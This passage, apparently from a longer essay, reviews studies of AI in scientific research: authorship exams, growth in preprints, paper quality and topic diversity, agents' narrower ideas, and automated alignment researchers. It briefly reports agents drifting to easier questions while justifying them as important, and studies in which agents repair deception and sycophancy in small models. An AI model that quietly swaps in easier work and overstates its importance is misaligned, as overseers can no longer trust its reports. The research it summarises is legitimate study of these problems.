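An exam with an AUC of 0.90 would still produce many false accusations. Suppose 100 of a conference's 1,000 authors can't defend their papers, and the pass mark fails 80 percent of them and 15 percent of everyone else, which is roughly what such an AUC allows. The exam would fail 80 of the 100 and 135 of the other 900, so most of the people it failed would understand their work. Payan and colleagues say a poor result shouldn't by itself count as a violation, and participants wanted human oversight and a way to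 appeal. Some participants began to doubt their own expertise when the automatic grader disagreed with them.

The study compared people who had worked on a paper with people who had barely seen it. An author who studied an agent's draft for a week would fall between the two groups and might well pass the exam. That would be a success, since the exam is meant to measure whether authors could check their work, whatever help they had. Passing doesn't show that they did check it or that the paper is right. But an author who knows the exam is coming has a reason to study the paper first, and in memory experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, advance warning of a test removed most of the harm from relying on an aid.

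Payan and colleagues base the questions on each author's statement of what they contributed. That is fair to a statistician in a large team, but the researcher who read twenty pages could list only what is in those pages and pass easily. Mo proposes that papers name the person responsible for verifying each AI contribution. The researcher would then have to put her name to the second half or leave it with no one named.

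## Effects on research quality and on ideas

Authorship rules deal with one paper at a time, but readers and referees also have to cope with the number of papers. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) estimated how many papers language models add, using 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science and law). To detect a model's help, they compared each abstract's wording with abstracts from before 2023 and with GPT-3.5 rewrites of those earlier abstracts. They counted an author as an adopter from the first paper that looked machine-assisted. Adopters then posted 36.2 percent more papers than similar non-adopters on arXiv, 52.9 percent more on bioRxiv and 59.8 percent more on SSRN.

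The method may inflate these figures. It can detect that an author has started using AI only when they post a paper, so the detected start tends to fall in a productive period. People who are about to write more may also be more eager to try a model. The increase was largest for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, reaching 89.3 percent on bioRxiv, which suggests that much of it came from AI making it easier to write in English. The data also end before agents could take a project from question to draft.

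Submissions have grown faster since then. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv's monthly submissions doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in two, to 40,363 in September 2026. On 1 October arXiv limited each author to two new papers a month, which Boboris calls a stopgap. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received 42,152 papers that month, another record.

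That was 4.4 percent more than in September, compared with average growth of about 2.8 percent a month over the previous two years. One month of data isn't enough to judge the cap's effect, because nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. But the cap affects only people who want to post more than two papers a month. An author can still go from one paper a year to three, and co-authors can take turns submitting.

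### More papers and better papers

None of these figures measures quality. The extra papers may report more research, the same research in smaller pieces, or projects that researchers would once have dropped. Suppose a field publishes 100 papers a year and 30 of them are useful. If AI raises the total to 150 and the useful share falls to 20 percent, the field still gets 30 useful papers, but readers have to look through 50 more papers to find them.

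Kusumegi and colleagues used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference as a rough measure of a paper's quality, and calculated the complexity of its writing from the length of its sentences and words. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published if they showed no sign of AI help, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, followed the same pattern.

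This means that complex prose is no longer a sign of careful work, so referees have lost a shortcut for judging quality, much as mathematicians may lose the "smell" of a proof. AI-assisted papers aren't necessarily worse on average. Some referees may also have marked papers down because they recognised a model's style.

Other studies compare AI-assisted papers with other papers more directly. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) examined 69,209 papers in health informatics and found that the AI-assisted ones had about as much impact as the others. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) analysed over a million publications from 2004 to 2024 and rated a paper as creative if it was both novel and well cited. Papers that used AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to reach the top tenth for creativity, which is a large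 difference given that only about one paper in ten does.

Ding, Lawson and Shapira, however, counted a paper as using AI if it applied or developed an AI method as part of the research, such as a neural network for classifying images. Most of the period they studied came before research agents. Researchers may also cite papers more because their methods are fashionable. Ding, Lawson and Shapira cite other recent work on grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health. AI-assisted proposals were more likely to win funding but less distinct from earlier research, so success in winning funding is a poor measure of originality.

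All these measures depend on the opinions of referees, funders or citing authors, and none counts errors. Alfaqeeh and colleagues counted errors, but only in agents' papers, so their audit can't show whether people make fewer.

### Whether scientists study fewer topics

A larger literature could still cover a narrower range of topics. The best-known evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024). They analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025 and used a language model to identify 310,957 that used AI methods. A second model represented each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar topics lie close together. They then drew random batches of AI papers and of non-AI papers and measured the diameter of the region each batch covered. The median diameter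 was 4.63 percent smaller for the AI papers.

Papers that use AI cluster more tightly than other papers, but science as a whole may not have narrowed. The AI papers made up only 0.75 percent of the total, and a tight cluster narrows a field only if scientists abandon other topics to join it.

Hao and colleagues found that papers using AI concentrate on topics with plentiful data, but scientists choose whether to use AI, and many of those who do might have studied these topics anyway. The same self-selection affects their finding that scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers, although a gap remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers. They acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Most of the AI in their data is machine learning from before ChatGPT.

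*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for changes in whole disciplines. It used the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and measured how much the words and technical terms in randomly chosen pairs of papers overlapped. Physics and mathematics hardly changed. Papers in computer science became more alike, but this trend began long before ChatGPT and has slowed slightly since 2021.

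In the health and life sciences, diversity seemed to fall much faster after 2022. Bekkerman and colleagues traced much of the fall to standard passages about licences, software and authors' contributions, which had become more common in biomedical papers. When they removed 105 such phrases from the technical terms, the trend came close to the steady trends in physics and mathematics. Without this correction, readers could easily have blamed language models for the faster fall.

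A discipline-wide average can also hide a change among the people who use AI most. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, therefore followed 775,323 individual scientists, mostly in biomedical fields. Between 2022 and 2025, the average number of fields in which a scientist published rose from 2.3 to 2.8, 15.6 percent above the earlier trend. The share of scientists who published in a field new to them rose from 30.4 to 35.5 percent.

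Zheng and colleagues then compared authors whose recent papers showed strong signs of AI writing with similar authors whose papers showed almost none. The first group already ranged more widely before 2022, so much of the later difference reflects who takes up AI tools. The gap widened after 2022, which could be an effect of AI or of something else authors in the first group have in common.

Scientists can each broaden their range while their papers become more alike, as would happen if ten biologists studying different topics all adopted the same image-recognition method. Zheng and colleagues found little sign of this, since scientists who published outside their main field were spread more evenly across other fields than before.

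The evidence on references is more consistent. Kusumegi and colleagues found that adopters were 11.9 percent more likely to cite books, and that their references were on average four and a half months newer and had slightly fewer citations. In health informatics, the AI-assisted papers had narrower topics but drew on more varied sources. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026) describes a similar combination across science from 2010 to 2025, so AI may not be the only cause. Models make unfamiliar sources easy to find, but a citation doesn't show that the author read the source.

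The effect probably depends on what people use AI for. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) suggests that using AI as part of the research method can make new combinations possible, but using it to help with the writing makes it easier to repeat familiar ways of presenting a topic.

### Ideas that agents propose

An agent that chooses its own ideas could have a stronger effect than a tool that people direct. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 research ideas in 155 areas with five set-ups and five language models. Each run started from five related papers, and the prompts asked for novel ideas. Tang and Yang turned ideas and human papers into points in a shared space and compared them:

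| Measure | Agents' ideas | Human papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average distance between ideas in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Average distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |

The second row probably exaggerates the difference, because the human papers only had to cite one of the five starting papers, perhaps for a single method, whereas the agents were asked to work from all five. The third row measures whether agents anticipated what people would study next, which a truly original idea might not do. The first row is the fairest comparison. The agents' breadth was 7.5 percent below that of the human papers, and the pattern held in every field except mathematics. Even so, this row compares human research that was carried out and published with agents' ideas that nobody carried out.

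Using several models helped a little. Ideas from two different models were 0.570 apart on average, which closes about a third of the gap. GPT-5.4 produced the narrowest range of ideas of the five models. The other four were fairly small open-weight models, so the result is not evidence that a more capable model automatically searches more widely.

A further difficulty in open-ended research is that agents have no score to measure their progress by. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, warn that agents may then turn to easier questions and justify them as important, a form of the streetlight effect. Two of the systems they tested seemed to do this when asked about structure in a language model's outputs. Both mostly described the structure and didn't go on to its wider implications.

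To counteract this, Du and Chung had a supervising agent make the others stick to a direction for a minimum period. Each agent also had to consider at intervals whether human researchers would find its work important. Du and Chung gave the six agents the main question from each of three recent machine-learning papers and withheld the findings. The agents recovered 62.7 percent of the findings on average, while the other research systems tested recovered at most 20.6 percent. Without the supervisor and the periodic reflection on importance, the share recovered for one question fell from 75.8 to 57.9 percent.

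The models might have seen one or more of the papers in training. But the other systems ran on the same models and recovered no more than 19.2 percent of the findings on that question, so memory alone can't explain the result. The test also gave the agents questions that people had already found worth asking. Even then, the agents put considerable effort into directions that researchers consider uninteresting.

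### When agents can see a score

When a program scores every attempt, agents don't have to judge their own progress. Anthropic published two studies of this arrangement in 2026. In the first, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents an open problem in AI alignment, how to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

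The team ran nine agents with a different, deliberately vague starting direction for each, and another nine with no directions. Claude sorted their ideas into eleven families of methods, and the team measured variety by the Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ × log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of ideas that belong to family i. If nine agents pursue nine different families, H is about 3.2 bits. If six pursue one family and three pursue another, it is about 0.9. The agents without directions soon converged on a few families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own output. Those with directions kept exploring different families, improved faster and finished with a higher score.

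Detailed ideas didn't have the same benefit. When the team had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the agents did much worse. The ideas clustered around a few families, and many that sounded sensible failed in practice.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) tested whether ideas from experienced researchers would help AI agents. Groups of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to fix ten known faults in small language models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users against the facts). For seven of the faults, 28 people who had published on them supplied 30 ideas. Thirty runs each started from one of these ideas, and in 30 others the agents chose their own direction. The two sets of runs reached similar scores. The variety of methods declined slightly during the main runs while scores kept rising. For sycophancy,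 98 percent of the methods took the same basic approach.

These results are compatible because the two studies tested different kinds of help. The vague directions in the first study led agents to try different approaches, which could help even if no single direction was especially good. The human ideas in the second study were specific plans, more like the detailed ideas that had failed in the first. Agents could also abandon a human idea after a fair try, and every group had a survey of methods from the literature. If a well-known method works, agents lose little by all refining it instead of trying alternatives.

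One result fits this explanation less well. Chen and colleagues also gave each of five agents a different human idea, an arrangement similar to the one that had helped in the first study, but it made no difference. The newer model, the survey or the more familiar problems could each be the reason, but neither study varied them separately. The first study also compared only one team of nine with another, so chance may have affected its result.

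The second study also compares human and AI ideas after execution. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, because the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' best method was also picked from about 150, and the best human idea from about four per fault. If the noise in the scores is normally distributed, the best of 150 equally good ideas would score about 2.6 standard deviations above their average by luck alone, and the best of four about one.

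The human ideas also did poorly when they were tried. For three of the seven faults, none of them scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. Judging ideas before trying them is therefore unreliable, even when experts propose them.

Agents can also produce more unusual ideas when required to. In two further runs, an AI judge rejected any method it didn't find novel enough. The winning methods received higher novelty ratings than the human ideas and scored at least as well on the benchmarks. In a separate test of behaviour, one of these methods did much better than the usual method and the other did worse.

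Wen and colleagues write that they understood and verified the agents' solutions in far less time than they would have needed to come up with them. This suggests that r is low for problems of this kind. But people had chosen the problems and built the tests, and that help isn't available for research without a score.

### Whether ideas come from doing the work

Carrying out a study can suggest the next one, as when an experiment fails in an interesting way or a dataset contains something nobody was looking for. Tao makes a similar point about the by-products of human proofs. The argument is that people will run out of good ideas if agents do this work.

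In *reflections on vibe researching*, Joshua Gans, a professor at the University of Toronto, describes a year that came close to a trial of this. He had a long list of undeveloped ideas for economics papers. In 2025 he worked through it with AI at every stage, aiming for speed and submitting papers without first discussing them with colleagues. Journals accepted a few of the papers, but no top journal accepted any.

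Gans explains that when a project gets difficult, a researcher normally has to decide whether to continue. With AI, he ran into difficulties less often, so he finished papers he might otherwise have dropped, including one on waiting at airports and one on leaving a theatre. He learned from referees that these papers mattered less than he had thought. He also padded better papers with extra sections because the sections were easy to produce. He calls his attempt at fast research with little human input a failure, and now waits at least a month before releasing a paper.

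The average quality of papers should fall somewhat when they take less time to write. Suppose a researcher has ten ideas, worth 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 weeks of effort. If a paper takes six weeks, only the top four ideas are worth more than the time they take, and their average value is 8.5. If a paper takes two weeks, the top eight are worth writing, and the average falls to 6.5. But the total value rises from 34 to 52, and the work falls from 24 weeks to 16.

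This calculation assumes that the researcher knows what each idea is worth. Gans found that he often didn't, because he had skipped the points at which he would have asked himself whether an idea was any good. The calculation also leaves out the time of the referees who told him what his ideas were worth.

His account is an anecdote about one economist using the models of 2025. The referees' decisions are some outside evidence of quality, but he doesn't compare them with his results from earlier years. He doesn't report running out of ideas, but he had a stock of them from before the experiment, so one year couldn't show whether delegation would stop new ones from coming. One episode suggests that AI may instead help with ideas. AI helped him understand a very dense economics paper, and he then used it to write several papers whose ideas he considers better.

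Roots of Progress' *AI is already 10x-ing academic research. How do we get to 100x?* makes the opposing case. Its author, who worked on the original voting study, describes AI as a way to do far more research, and quotes Gans as using it for "all of the bullshit work". Much of that work probably teaches nobody anything. Straus learned which data to distrust by searching county documents, but would have learned little from reformatting a table. A researcher can spend the time saved on reading, talking to colleagues or trying a riskier question.

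The wider range of references and the moves into new fields are consistent with this view, but self-selection makes them weak evidence for it. Many scientists report growing backlogs of untested hypotheses, so a lack of ideas isn't their immediate problem. In the ChatGPT logs, scientists mostly brought their own questions or ideas.

Agents could make failures more useful. Wen and colleagues point out that their agents record every negative result and dead end, while researchers usually publish only what worked. People who read these logs can learn from experiments they didn't run. But reading them uses up some of the time saved by delegating, and the logs often omit the reason for a decision.

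*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises two of Gans's theoretical models, in which AI fills the gaps between existing results. AI of limited or moderate ability makes work in familiar areas easier, so scientists do more of it. They choose more novel research only once AI passes a threshold of ability. Current agents could therefore encourage incremental work even if later ones do the opposite, but the models don't measure how close today's agents are to that threshold.

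The studies above don't measure whether people who delegate the execution have worse ideas afterwards. The nearest evidence comes from Zheng and colleagues, who also analysed statements of who did what in 137,120 papers. After 2022, conceptual roles became less common, and work on software and validation became more common. People may be contributing fewer ideas, or teams may only be dividing the work more sharply and leaving the ideas to fewer members. A direct test would randomly assign researchers to carry out a project themselves or hand it to agents, then have experts compare their next proposals without knowing who had used agents.

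### Where future checkers learn

The people who replace today's checkers may not have years of experience doing research by hand. In the data from Hao and colleagues, teams that used AI averaged 1.99 junior scientists (people who had not yet led a project), compared with 2.89 on other teams. That is 31 percent fewer, while the number of established scientists was only 11 percent lower. Junior scientists who used AI also became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. If AI caused these differences, fewer people would be learning to check research, and they would have less time to learn before leading projects. But these are only associations, and the data mostly predate research agents.

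Schwartz writes that second-year students in his field usually begin with a well-defined project that is sure to succeed, where they learn the techniques and make mistakes that their supervisor can easily spot. He chose this kind of project for Claude for much the same reason. The tasks that are safest to delegate are therefore often the ones on which people learn to recognise errors. If AI agents do these tasks instead, students may lose that training, which is how Catalini and colleagues' "missing junior loop" could arise in research.

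Departments could keep such projects as exercises and show students the agent's solution only after they have finished their own. Students would then practise doing the work and checking the agent's, but they would spend months on results that an agent could produce in days, and somebody would have to fund that time. Universities would also have to plan ahead. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* warns that a curriculum designed around today's models will take effect only after newer ones have replaced them.
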